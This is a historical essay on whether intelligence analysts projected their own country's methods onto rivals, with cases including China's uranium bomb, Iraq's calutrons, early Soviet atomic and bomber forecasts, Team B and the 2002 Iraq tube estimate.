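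The fallout did not persuade American analysts that they had misjudged Lanzhou. Two weeks after the explosion, Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, reported to the Secretary of State in *The Chinese Test* (1964) that most experts had thought a single building too small to make weapons-grade uranium, and that the new explanations were only just feasible. One was that Moscow had supplied the uranium, which he found hard to imagine. Another was that China had a second enrichment plant elsewhere. In the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies settled on the theory that Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and an unidentified electromagnetic plant had finished the job. On Zhang's account, Lanzhou had produced 90 per cent uranium by itself. Some American analysts did work out that a single building could have done this by running in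 batches instead of continuously, which is slower but may be good enough for a country that needs fuel for only a few bombs.

The evidence that mirror imaging led analysts to expect a plutonium bomb from China is mixed. They had evidence for uranium, since by September 1963 the uranium plant looked complete and ready to run from the outside, and the test tower made little sense without a bomb to put on it. If they had believed the plant was working, they would have expected a test in 1964. But their stated reasons for doubting it were about China. Hughes explained that they expected plutonium mainly because they felt strongly that the Chinese lacked the facilities to make weapons-grade uranium. Floor space, transformers and power lines are evidence about the rival, even when analysts misread them. Burr puts more weight on precedent, saying that Washington expected China to do what earlier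 nuclear powers had done and thought the evidence supported this.

The error also involved some contempt, since the August analysts found it easy to believe that China had built a test site before it had anything to test. The floor-space rule could be the most important piece of mirror imaging in the case if it came from American plants designed to supply a large arsenal, but the 1963 estimate does not give its source. Judging from the available papers, the presumption about plutonium was not the only cause of the technical misjudgment, but it probably made the misjudgment harder to notice.

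The mistake mattered more for forecasts of China's future arsenal than for the date, which Washington had nearly right by the end. Hughes warned that these forecasts would now range from very low, if the Soviet Union had supplied fuel for one or two devices, to very high, if there was another enrichment plant that nobody had found.

### Iraq's calutrons

Hughes also wrote that an electromagnetic plant could go undetected, though the method was an expensive way to produce more than small quantities. The United States had investigated it and given it up in favour of diffusion, he added, but Iraq built two electromagnetic plants in the 1980s.

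The method uses a calutron, a machine that the physicist Ernest Lawrence developed at the University of California during the Second World War. It heats a uranium compound into vapour, gives the atoms an electric charge, and fires them through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet. The magnet bends their paths into curves, and heavier atoms follow wider ones. For atoms with the same charge, accelerated by the same voltage, the radius of the curve is proportional to the square root of their mass. The path of U-238 is √(238/235), or about 1.0064, times as wide as that of U-235. If the U-235 follows a semicircle with a radius of 1.2 metres, the two beams land about 15 millimetres apart. Engineers put a collecting pocket at each spot.

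More than a thousand calutrons at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced most of the enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Most of the uranium fed into them ended up on their inside walls, and workers had to take the machines apart to wash it out. The magnets also used huge amounts of power. Diffusion plants proved much cheaper for enriching uranium by the ton, and the United States had shut down nearly all its calutrons by the end of 1946. It later declassified much of the technical information because the method seemed to have no military future.

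Iraq's situation was different. Israel had bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, which made the plutonium route look slow and vulnerable. Diffusion barriers and the fast-spinning rotors of gas centrifuges, another enrichment method, were hard to make or to import without attracting attention. A calutron is mostly iron, copper, vacuum pumps and power supplies. Iraqi factories could make many of the parts, and foreign suppliers could sell others without knowing what they were for. Because each calutron works separately, Iraq could start with a few and add more. To build a handful of bombs, it did not need to match the output of an American diffusion plant.

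The same features made the programme hard to see. Iraq did not need the uranium gas that diffusion and centrifuge plants run on, or the special barriers and rotors that export controls targeted. There was no reactor to give off heat or krypton. The calutrons needed a great deal of electricity, but at Tarmiya, the main plant north of Baghdad, the builders ran the supply underground from a distant substation. They also left out the conspicuous security fences that analysts associate with nuclear sites, and from the air Tarmiya looked like an ordinary industrial plant.

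Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies worried mainly about Iraq's purchases for gas centrifuges and the reactor fuel it held under international inspection. After the war the United Nations required Iraq to declare its nuclear programme, and its first declaration left out the enrichment work. An Iraqi who had fled the country described the electromagnetic enrichment programme to American officials. Inspectors at Tarmiya photographed large iron discs they could not explain, and John Googin, a chemist who had worked at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, recognised them as parts of calutrons, the machines used for electromagnetic enrichment. In late June inspectors caught up with a convoy of lorries near Fallujah and photographed the machines on board while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July. Only a few of the calutrons had been running,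 and they had made far too little enriched uranium for a bomb.

It took a wartime veteran to identify the retired method, which supports Clark's worry about what happens when the specialists move on. By the strict test, however, it is unproven that the agencies missed the calutrons because Americans had discarded their own. Analysts certainly would have judged Iraq's programme differently if they had known about Tarmiya. But their evidence before the war was mostly purchases and photographs that fitted many kinds of factory, and Iraq was working hard to keep it that way. They may have missed the calutrons because they lacked evidence of them, rather than because they dismissed it.

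If mirror imaging did harm in the Iraqi case, it did so earlier, when governments decided which equipment to control and which signs to look for. They based those lists on the methods that advanced nuclear states still used. Hughes's 1964 remark shows that American intelligence had considered the electromagnetic method and how easily it could be hidden, but that knowledge seems to have had little effect on the search by the 1980s.

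### A radar and a submarine

A rival can also take the expected route but make an unexpected engineering choice along the way, as with the Soviet radar Brandwein described in his 1966 talk. In 1960, U-2 aircraft photographed several very large radars at Sary Shagan, a Soviet missile-testing area in Kazakhstan. American engineers needed to know the radars' frequency to design warheads and decoys that could get past Soviet defences, but the photographs could not show it directly. Analysts settled on about 1,000 megahertz for the largest radar, which they called Hen House, because American developers were working on equivalent radars between 1,000 and 2,000 megahertz.

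In 1962 the Soviet Union exploded nuclear warheads at high altitude. The explosions left a cloud of electrically charged gas that reflected radar signals far enough for American receivers to pick them up. One was a powerful new signal in the VHF band, below 300 megahertz. Analysts showed little interest in it for a long time. Many seem to have convinced themselves that nobody would build a long-range VHF radar, because the cloud from a nuclear explosion would blind it. But the American research on this blackout effect came from tests in the tropics, and the Soviet Union was likely to put its radars in the Arctic, where blackout was a much smaller problem.

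By late 1964 most of the analytical groups had worked out that only a radar with Hen House's dimensions and orientation could have sent the signal. One group still disagreed, and the laboratories did not get the correct frequency in a form they could use for another two years. Brandwein did not estimate how many millions of dollars this cost.

This case comes closer to meeting the strict test than any of the more famous ones. The signal was on record in 1962, but analysts set it aside because of conclusions drawn from American designs and tests. The engineers needed the frequency from the analysts, so accepting the signal would have changed the most important part of the estimate. The evidence is limited, though, because Brandwein himself offers the analysts' state of mind only as a likely explanation.

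The submarine NATO called the Alfa similarly divided American analysts, but some were right early on. In the late 1960s Western observers noticed a small, unusual-looking submarine at a shipyard in Leningrad. A few analysts came to suspect that its hull was made of titanium, which is nearly as strong as good steel and little more than half as heavy. Their evidence included the odd look of the metal in photographs, a piece of scrap from the yard that turned out to be titanium, and Soviet technical writing on how to weld it.

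Most naval engineers did not believe that the Soviets had built a submarine hull from titanium. Hot titanium absorbs oxygen and nitrogen from the air and turns brittle, so welders have to shield every seam with an inert gas such as argon. American yards did this for small parts, but their engineers thought it impractical and far too expensive for a whole submarine. The Soviet yard had done it by filling large workshops and enclosures with argon. The argument lasted most of the 1970s before the minority who believed in the titanium hull prevailed. Some of the resistance came from contempt for Soviet welding, but much of it came from engineers who had considered titanium hulls for their own navy and rejected them.

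Western specialists associated titanium with deep diving, so once they accepted that the Alfa submarine had a titanium hull, they credited it with depths of 700 metres or more. It could safely dive to only about half that depth. Its designers had wanted a small, light boat that could exceed 40 knots.

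## When have analysts misjudged the effort a rival needed, or its aim?

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded a plutonium bomb in north-eastern Kazakhstan. American analysts had been looking for signs of plutonium production, so they did not mistake the technical route, as their successors did with China's first bomb. But their forecast of the date was years off, because they misjudged how hard it would be for a second country to build a bomb. In the 1950s they misjudged Soviet aims, forecasting a huge fleet of long-range bombers that Moscow had little wish to build.

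### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb ranged from three years to never. According to an official history from OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American military science, thought during the war that the Soviets could develop a bomb in three or four years. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts two forecasts that pointed to about 1951. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might take six years, and his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five in 1946. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, told Congress that the Soviets would need twenty years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010).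 President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the CIA's official forecast changed. In October 1946 analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 their forecast was more precise but less accurate, with mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They gave the same dates five days before the Soviet test. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that they repeated mid-1953 on 20 September, when an Air Force plane had already caught fallout from the explosion on its filters. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but he was counting from the earliest date. The most probable date was wrong by nearly four years.

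In War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* series, Vince Houghton, historian at the International Spy Museum, calls Groves's forecast a classic case of mirror imaging. Groves, he argues, assumed that the Soviets would do things exactly as the United States had. Houghton's main evidence is what American industrialists told Groves in 1945, when Groves was trying to find out how long the Soviets would need to copy the American plants.

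Four industrialists spoke on 1 June to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists who advised on atomic policy. Walter Carpenter was president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. He thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build such a plant, even with the basic plans. James White of Tennessee Eastman, which ran the calutrons at Oak Ridge, doubted that they could make precise enough equipment. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought that with captured German scientists they might have a pilot electromagnetic plant in nine months, but that a full plant would take at least three years. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought a gaseous diffusion plant would take them at least ten years, including five to develop the barrier. The committee came away believing that the United States had a lead of three to ten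 years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves heard the same testimony and still settled on 20 years, twice the longest of these estimates.

Groves's forecast depended on how much work he thought the bomb required and how fast he thought the Soviets could do it. He based his estimate of the work on the American programme. In the *Saturday Evening Post* in June 1948, he wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb in less than ten years even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge alone had needed 12,000 construction drawings, and the blueprints for all of Oak Ridge would weigh more than 230 tons.

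But a plutonium bomb does not need an enrichment plant. The Americans had built Oak Ridge as well as Hanford because during the war they could not tell which method would work first. Of the roughly $1.9 billion they spent, about three-fifths went to Oak Ridge and about a quarter to Hanford and Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, together. The Soviet Union was building an enrichment plant too, but its first bomb did not depend on it. Carpenter was the only one of the four executives whose estimate concerned plutonium, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three months after he gave his estimate.

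Groves therefore did project the American effort onto the Soviets, as Houghton says. But the Soviets' first bomb does not fit Houghton's broader claim that Groves went wrong by expecting them to do everything the American way. It was an implosion weapon, in which high explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. Lobner puts its force at about 22 kilotons and writes that, because of espionage, it may have been very similar to the Nagasaki bomb. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that Lavrenti Beria, the secret-police chief who ran the project, telephoned a man at the test site who had also watched American tests and shouted, "Did it look like the American one?"

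In one respect the Soviets followed the American method more closely than the CIA realised. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow down the neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water, a rare form of water. The American reactors at Hanford used graphite. The CIA knew the Soviets could produce heavy water on a large scale, but as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains, it did not know that they had chosen graphite for their plutonium reactors.

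The American schedule would have been a fairly good guide to the Soviet one. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from the summer of 1942 to the first test in July 1945. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 and had a bomb four years later. An analyst who assumed that the Soviets would match American methods and pace would have predicted a bomb in 1948, one year too early. To predict twenty years, Groves had to believe that Soviet industry was many times slower than American industry.

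This belief came mostly from contempt. In May 1945 Groves had telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow. Read told him that the Soviet mechanics there were so bad that they let the machinery pound itself to death, and that the Soviets would not live long enough to copy the American plants. Read was judging the whole country by one factory, though he was not mirror imaging, because he was using evidence about the rival. When Truman heard about the test, he wondered how "those Asiatics" had managed something so complicated. Neither man took into account that the Soviet government could give a single project priority for the country's best engineers, scarce materials and labour, including prisoners.

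### Uranium and the CIA's arithmetic

The CIA analysts were less contemptuous than Groves, and their reasoning is easier to follow. Most were nuclear physicists and engineers, and many had worked in the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They wrote in 1946 that they based their forecasts partly on "our own past experience", and Steury argues that this experience became their framework for everything else.

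In their report of 1 June 1947, the analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed two years and seven months to get from that reactor to a bomb. If the Soviets matched this pace "in the worst case", they would have a bomb in January 1950, which the analysts called the absolute lower limit.

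The first Soviet reactor had started in Moscow in December 1946, and the bomb followed two years and eight months later. The American interval was almost exactly right, and the analysts' starting date was only about five months late. Most of their error came from treating the American pace as the fastest possible and adding three and a half years for Soviet difficulties.

The Soviets also had the advantages of a follower. They knew that a bomb would work, and they had German scientists, stolen designs, and the official account of the Manhattan Project that the American government published in 1945. Distillation can similarly reduce the effort a follower needs in AI. Burr reports that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it they would presumably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, which is when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz, and British intelligence expected one. Those forecasts were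 about as good as anyone unaware of the spies could have made. But the CIA's analysts knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and as late as 1950 they did not believe that Moscow had gained anything from the espionage.

They discounted the spies and the German scientists mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's known rich ore, some of which was more than half uranium. Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, so producing a ton of the metal took 50 to 100 tons of Soviet ore, compared with two tons of the richest ore. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know about the deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

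Analysts did have evidence that the Soviets were making uranium metal in quantity. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of very pure calcium a day. Chemists can use calcium to extract uranium metal from its compounds, and nobody had any other use for so much calcium of that purity. By January the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's figures, and shipping papers later showed three railway wagons of calcium leaving for Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were producing uranium.

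The analysts calculated that this was enough calcium for 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They set the result aside because Soviet ore reserves could not support a programme of that size. Yet the same report estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of uranium oxide, which contains about 435 tons of uranium. The first Soviet plutonium reactor, which started in June 1948, needed only about 150 tons. A shortage of ore could have limited the number of Soviet bombs, but it was a poor reason to expect the first one years later.

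The Bitterfeld evidence nearly meets the strict test for mirror imaging, since the analysts had it in time and would have moved up their estimated date for the Soviet bomb if they had believed it. But their reason for rejecting it does not seem to have been that Americans did things differently. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist who worked on the case, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that scientists used to hard data distrusted reports from secret sources. He also points out that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb, so inattention may have played a part.

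The analysts had some grounds for expecting delay. In his July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Hillenkoetter told Truman that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress the previous summer. He added that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than the agency had thought, but he kept mid-1953 as the most probable date.

One official did adjust an American figure to Soviet circumstances. In a 1949 note on the size of a future Soviet stockpile, Arneson, who advised the State Department on atomic energy, discussed how much plutonium the Soviets would get from their uranium. Engineers can get more by leaving the fuel in the reactor longer, at some extra risk. The United States had been cautious and was only then moving to a higher rate. Arneson thought the Soviets would be more willing to take the risk because they had less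 uranium, and he accepted an estimate that assumed twice the rate the Americans had achieved so far. He added that if the Soviets did not take the risk, their maximum stockpile would shrink by as much as half.

### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could attack the United States from Soviet territory. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 used to refuel other aircraft in flight. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, gives these figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The forecasts caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". By 1958 the CIA had discredited the idea, largely by using U-2 photographs to estimate how many aircraft Soviet factories were making.

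The United States relied on bombers for its nuclear forces in the 1950s because its more than a thousand medium jet bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in allied countries or by refuelling in the air. The Soviet Union had no such bases near the United States, and its heavy jet bomber, which NATO called the Bison, could not reach most American targets and return. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that the designer suggested bombing the United States and landing in Mexico, which Khrushchev thought absurd. Missiles did not have to return, and no defence in the 1950s could shoot them down, so Moscow put its money into them.

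This part of the error concerned the route, since bombers and missiles are two ways of attacking the same country, but the analysts also misjudged the aim. Moscow gave high priority to striking the American and allied forces around its borders, which could hit Soviet territory within a few hours. In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tankers by 1959 to extend the reach of its bombers, even though the Soviet air force had never refuelled aircraft in flight. It acquired about 70. Analysts also expected the number of Soviet medium bombers, which were suited to targets in Europe and Asia, to level off at about 700, but it rose to more than twice that.

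Garthoff describes the tanker forecast as a case of projecting American priorities onto Soviet planners. The evidence supports him, because the forecasts were too high for weapons that could reach the United States and too low for weapons aimed at its allies. Analysts who simply wanted to exaggerate the threat would have overestimated both. In 1963 the estimators admitted they had difficulty understanding why Moscow put so much into forces for "peripheral" areas, though these were peripheral only from an American point of view, and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging.

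The overestimate of Soviet bombers had other causes besides mirror imaging. Analysts had little information on Soviet aircraft production before the U-2 flights began in 1956. They also tended to give the worst plausible case, reasoning that an underestimate could bring disaster while an overestimate would only waste money. The bomber projections came from the Air Force, which had an interest in predicting a large Soviet fleet because it wanted a large fleet of its own.

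### The missile estimates

The agencies' forecasts of Soviet missiles became less accurate after Sputnik. Between 1954 and early 1957 they expected the first Soviet intercontinental missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In December the agencies forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961.

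The first Soviet missile was too bulky to deploy in large numbers, and Moscow had decided to wait for a better one. Soviet engineers paused their tests for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy took this as a sign of technical problems, but the Air Force concluded that the missile worked and that the Soviets were already deploying it. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had deployed only a few.

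In the following years the estimates were too low. In 1964 the estimators expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. They reasoned that Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack and that a few hundred well-protected ones would do. As Garthoff points out, the United States also wanted to deter an attack and was building more than 1,000. The estimators had assumed that Moscow would follow American theory and overlooked American practice, which would have been the better guide.

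The table gives the main forecasts with the figures that Garthoff later compiled.

| Date of forecast | Soviet weapon | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | 150 at most |
| 1954 | Tanker aircraft | 850 by 1959 | About 70 |
| 1954–57 | Jet medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than 1,400 by 1960 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missiles | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
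| 1960 | Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 by mid-1961 | 709 in 1964 |
| 1964 | Intercontinental missiles | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |

### Team B

By the mid-1970s critics were using the low forecasts against the CIA. Members of a board that advised the president on intelligence thought the agency was too complacent about Soviet aims, and they asked for a competing assessment. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, agreed to let a panel of outsiders see the secret evidence and write one. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel, known as Team B. Its members included Paul Nitze, who later campaigned against SALT II.

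*Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), later published by the U.S. Department of State, called mirror imaging perhaps the gravest cause of the CIA's misunderstanding of Soviet objectives. Team B argued that analysts had plenty of photographs and signals but interpreted them with American ideas and neglected what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed that Moscow built nuclear weapons only to deter an attack. Team B believed that Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and that they wanted superiority so they could pressure the West without one.

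The charge had some basis in the estimates of the 1960s, when analysts assumed Moscow would be satisfied with a modest deterrent. They had largely dropped this idea by 1969, when they concluded that the Soviets wanted at least rough parity with the United States. Team B acknowledged that the latest estimates were more realistic but thought they still understated the Soviet commitment to winning a war.

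Team B's own forecasts did badly. It expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. The panel overestimated the accuracy of the largest Soviet missiles, which added to fears that a surprise attack could destroy American missiles on the ground. It predicted a mobile missile defence that the Soviets never fielded. It denied that the civilian economy was holding back Soviet military growth, although Moscow had just cut the growth of its military spending and would not raise it again for nine years. It also worried about new ways of detecting submarines without sonar, and regarded the lack of evidence for a Soviet programme as ominous. Forecasts based on such reasoning cannot be proved wrong, much like the annual forecasts of Soviet radar that frustrated Clark.

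Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms were mistaken. He was defending his former agency in one of its own publications, so he is not impartial, but the numbers of bombers and missiles can be checked. Soviet leaders' beliefs are harder to establish. Garthoff finds no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war, but admits that the question still cannot be fully resolved.

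He also objects to the panel's claim that the Soviet build-up exceeded what mutual deterrence required. The Soviet Union added 1,050 long-range missiles and bombers between 1968 and 1972, while the United States had added 1,060 in the five years before that. If the American build-up was consistent with deterrence, the Soviet one could have been too. Team B also drew on Soviet military writings, but these could not show that the numbers were excessive.

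Team B listed the division between "strategic" and "peripheral" forces among the American ideas that did not fit Soviet thinking. Yet the panel overestimated the range of the Backfire, a medium bomber that the Soviet Union deployed mainly for use in Europe and Asia. It also worried that Moscow would convert its new intermediate-range missiles to reach the United States, which Moscow never did. Like the analysts who had predicted 850 tankers, the panel assumed that Soviet planners cared most about the targets that mattered most to Americans.

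## How common is the error, and what happens when analysts overcorrect?

The Chinese bomb, the bomber gap and the Iraqi calutrons are well-known cases because the estimates were wrong, so they can't show how often analysts err by projecting their own side's path onto a rival. Governments investigate failures and historians write about them, but an analyst who correctly expects a rival to take the same route gets little attention.

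The record can be badly distorted if historians write more about failures than successes. Suppose analysts forecast 100 times that a rival will take the same route as their own country, and they are right 80 times. Historians later write about 15 of the 20 failures and 2 of the 80 successes. Their readers find 15 failures in 17 cases, or 88 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent.

Correct guesses are easy to find. American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb to use plutonium, and it did. After the war, the Soviet Union built a long-range bomber, the Tu-4, by copying the American B-29, three of which had landed in its far east in 1944. Anyone who assumed that the Tu-4 would perform much like a B-29 was about right, though its appearance was good evidence of its origin. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian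 and Argentine nuclear programmes. One of these, a British report from 1965, correctly predicted that India's first device, tested in 1974, would use plutonium, but exaggerated how quickly India could test one.

### Counting the estimates

A fairer test includes every estimate on a subject, right or wrong. Researchers have tried this with declassified estimates of foreign nuclear programmes, and their results differ widely.

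"Misestimation" (2014), a study of American estimates by the political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, covers 16 of the 25 states that researchers think tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concludes that American analysts overestimated programmes much more often than they underestimated them or got them right. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper with the same subtitle, appears to be an early version. By 2010 Montgomery was reporting overestimates for nine of 16 countries, according to Koch's *Weapons grade*.

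The 2006 paper attributes the errors mainly to policy, with smaller but significant contributions from culture, organisations and institutions. Montgomery argues that a government's existing policy toward a country distorts its analysts' conclusions. In the 1990s, while Washington had some diplomatic contact with North Korea, analysts thought it was on course to make a few bombs, probably from plutonium. After relations worsened in the early 2000s, they declared that it was also enriching uranium with centrifuges, which Montgomery considered dubious. In November 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The analysts may have reached their conclusion too early, but if they overestimated the programme, they did so by less than he believed.

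Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, and East and West German estimates from the Cold War and found nearly the opposite. He writes in Good Authority that British and American estimates were well over 90 per cent correct, while the German agencies were wrong half the time. He adds that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) scored close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of the testable ones were correct, but the early ones were less accurate. According to the online appendix, analysts made 32 testable predictions in 1957 and 1958 that a country would pursue the bomb, and 18 were wrong. Of the 14 assessments they stated as certain in those years, six were correct. From 1960 to 1966, 29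 of 31 such assessments were correct.

The early errors included at least two false alarms each about Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. These were advanced industrial countries, and analysts may have assumed that because these countries could build the bomb, they wanted it. That assumption would come easily to people whose own government had built the bomb as soon as it could. It would be mirror imaging about a country's aims, but the figures alone don't show that analysts reasoned this way.

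The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Montgomery and Mount looked at states that had probably tried for a bomb, so their sample leaves out most correct judgments that a country had no programme. Miller includes such judgments, even easy ones about Denmark and Albania. The results also depend on how predictions are scored. In 1969 British analysts predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years, and India's test came five years and four months later. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* counts the prediction as literally correct, but a policymaker who had relied on it might disagree.

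None of these totals measures how often analysts mirror-imaged a rival's technical route. In Miller's data, 13 of 15 assessments of China count as correct because they concerned whether China wanted nuclear weapons. Analysts could be right about that and still be wrong about which fuel it would use. The direction of an error also doesn't identify its cause, because using one's own country as the model can make a rival look either too fast or too slow. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), forecasts that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles a year were extrapolated from American industry. The article cites the historian Lawrence Freedman's finding that analysts often used "the American analogue" to settle ambiguous points.

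The counts limit how much mirror imaging can explain, because American analysts had the same national history when they were right as when they were wrong. If Bollfrass and Miller are even roughly correct, mirror imaging either does little harm most of the time or often leads to the right answer. Montgomery and Mount would presumably class it under culture or organisations, which they treat as secondary causes.

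### Other explanations for the same failures

An estimate can also fail because the agency has too few reports, the rival deceives it, nobody treats the question as urgent, or the government wants a particular answer.

Too little collection is the simplest of these explanations. Collection clearly matters for establishing whether a plant exists, but it matters less for judging what a government intends. In the Indian and Argentine cases, more information about intentions did not by itself make estimates more accurate. Miller considers whether the first American spy satellites, introduced in 1959, could explain why estimates improved in the 1960s. The satellites mostly photographed countries other than the European allies and Japan, where the improvement had occurred.

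Deception is harder to measure because successful deception leaves no trace. Bollfrass offers indirect evidence that it matters. Estimates tended to be better where international inspectors worked under stricter rules, and he argues that inspectors make secret work harder to hide even when they check only declared plants.

Low priority and poor organisation are well-supported explanations in particular cases. Houghton called Groves's twenty-year forecast a classic case of mirror imaging, but his book *The Nuclear Spies* gives a different main explanation. According to Jackson's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton argues that American atomic intelligence succeeded against Germany because Groves ran it centrally, and failed against the Soviet Union because nobody did. Mirror imaging cannot explain this difference, because Groves reasoned from the American programme in both cases.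 In 1961 an official review of the failure to detect Israel's programme in time likewise called for more attention to the subject, more collection and more sharing between agencies.

Analysts can also mirror-image because thin reporting, deception or neglect has left gaps in what they know about a rival. In those cases, better collection would prevent the error without changing how analysts think.

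### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 an American estimate wrongly held that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, traces this error to an earlier mistake in the opposite direction, though most people attribute it to political pressure. In November 1990 the agencies had judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned about the calutrons and other enrichment work, and realised that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

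For the next ten years analysts watched for signs that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program and found no firm evidence. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, but in 1997 they admitted they could not tell whether it had already started. As late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken any major steps to revive the program.

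In March 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of 81-millimetre tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy. The CIA concluded that they were rotors for gas centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were more likely casings for artillery rockets.

The Energy Department had a much stronger case. In 1996 Iraq had told inspectors that it made 81-millimetre rockets from this alloy, and the tubes in those rockets had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes it was now seeking. The tubes would have made poor centrifuge rotors. A prototype that Iraq had built with German help before the Gulf War could do four to five times as much enrichment as a machine made from one of them. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to fuel one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes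 for at least 100,000, and no country pursuing its first weapons had ever run so many.

The CIA described the rocket explanation as a probable cover story. In September 2002 one of its officers suggested finding out the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The October estimate called the tubes "compelling evidence" of a revived programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted the conclusion for other reasons. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had wanted the tubes for rockets.

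The WMD Commission considered the analysts' starting hypothesis reasonable because Iraq had hidden weapons before. Their mistake was to become so committed to it that they demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons and took contrary reports as signs of concealment. During 2002 they worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The political scientist Robert Jervis similarly thinks, in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), that their inferences were more plausible than the alternatives at the time but that they were far too sure of them.

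If a rival hides his work well, finding nothing is only weak evidence that he has no programme, but it isn't evidence that he has one. Suppose an analyst gives Iraq an even chance of having a programme and thinks a search would miss a real one 80 per cent of the time and would always find nothing if there were none. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a programme falls from 50 per cent to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or 44 per cent. If he thinks a search would always miss a real programme, the chance stays at 50 per cent. It could rise only if Iraq were more likely to arouse suspicion without a programme than with one. Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets was also weak evidence, because Iraq would have said so either way. The dimensions of its 1996 rockets were better evidence, because analysts could check them against the tubes.

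The CIA may also have applied a sound lesson from 1991 to the wrong case. Its analysts conceded that the tubes matched only dated centrifuge designs, but argued that Iraq would build what it could rather than the best design. Iraq had done this with its calutrons, although the commission does not say that the analysts had them in mind. The Energy Department expected a modern centrifuge because Iraq had been working on a modern European design before the war. That expectation rested on evidence about Iraq, although it could look like mirror imaging.

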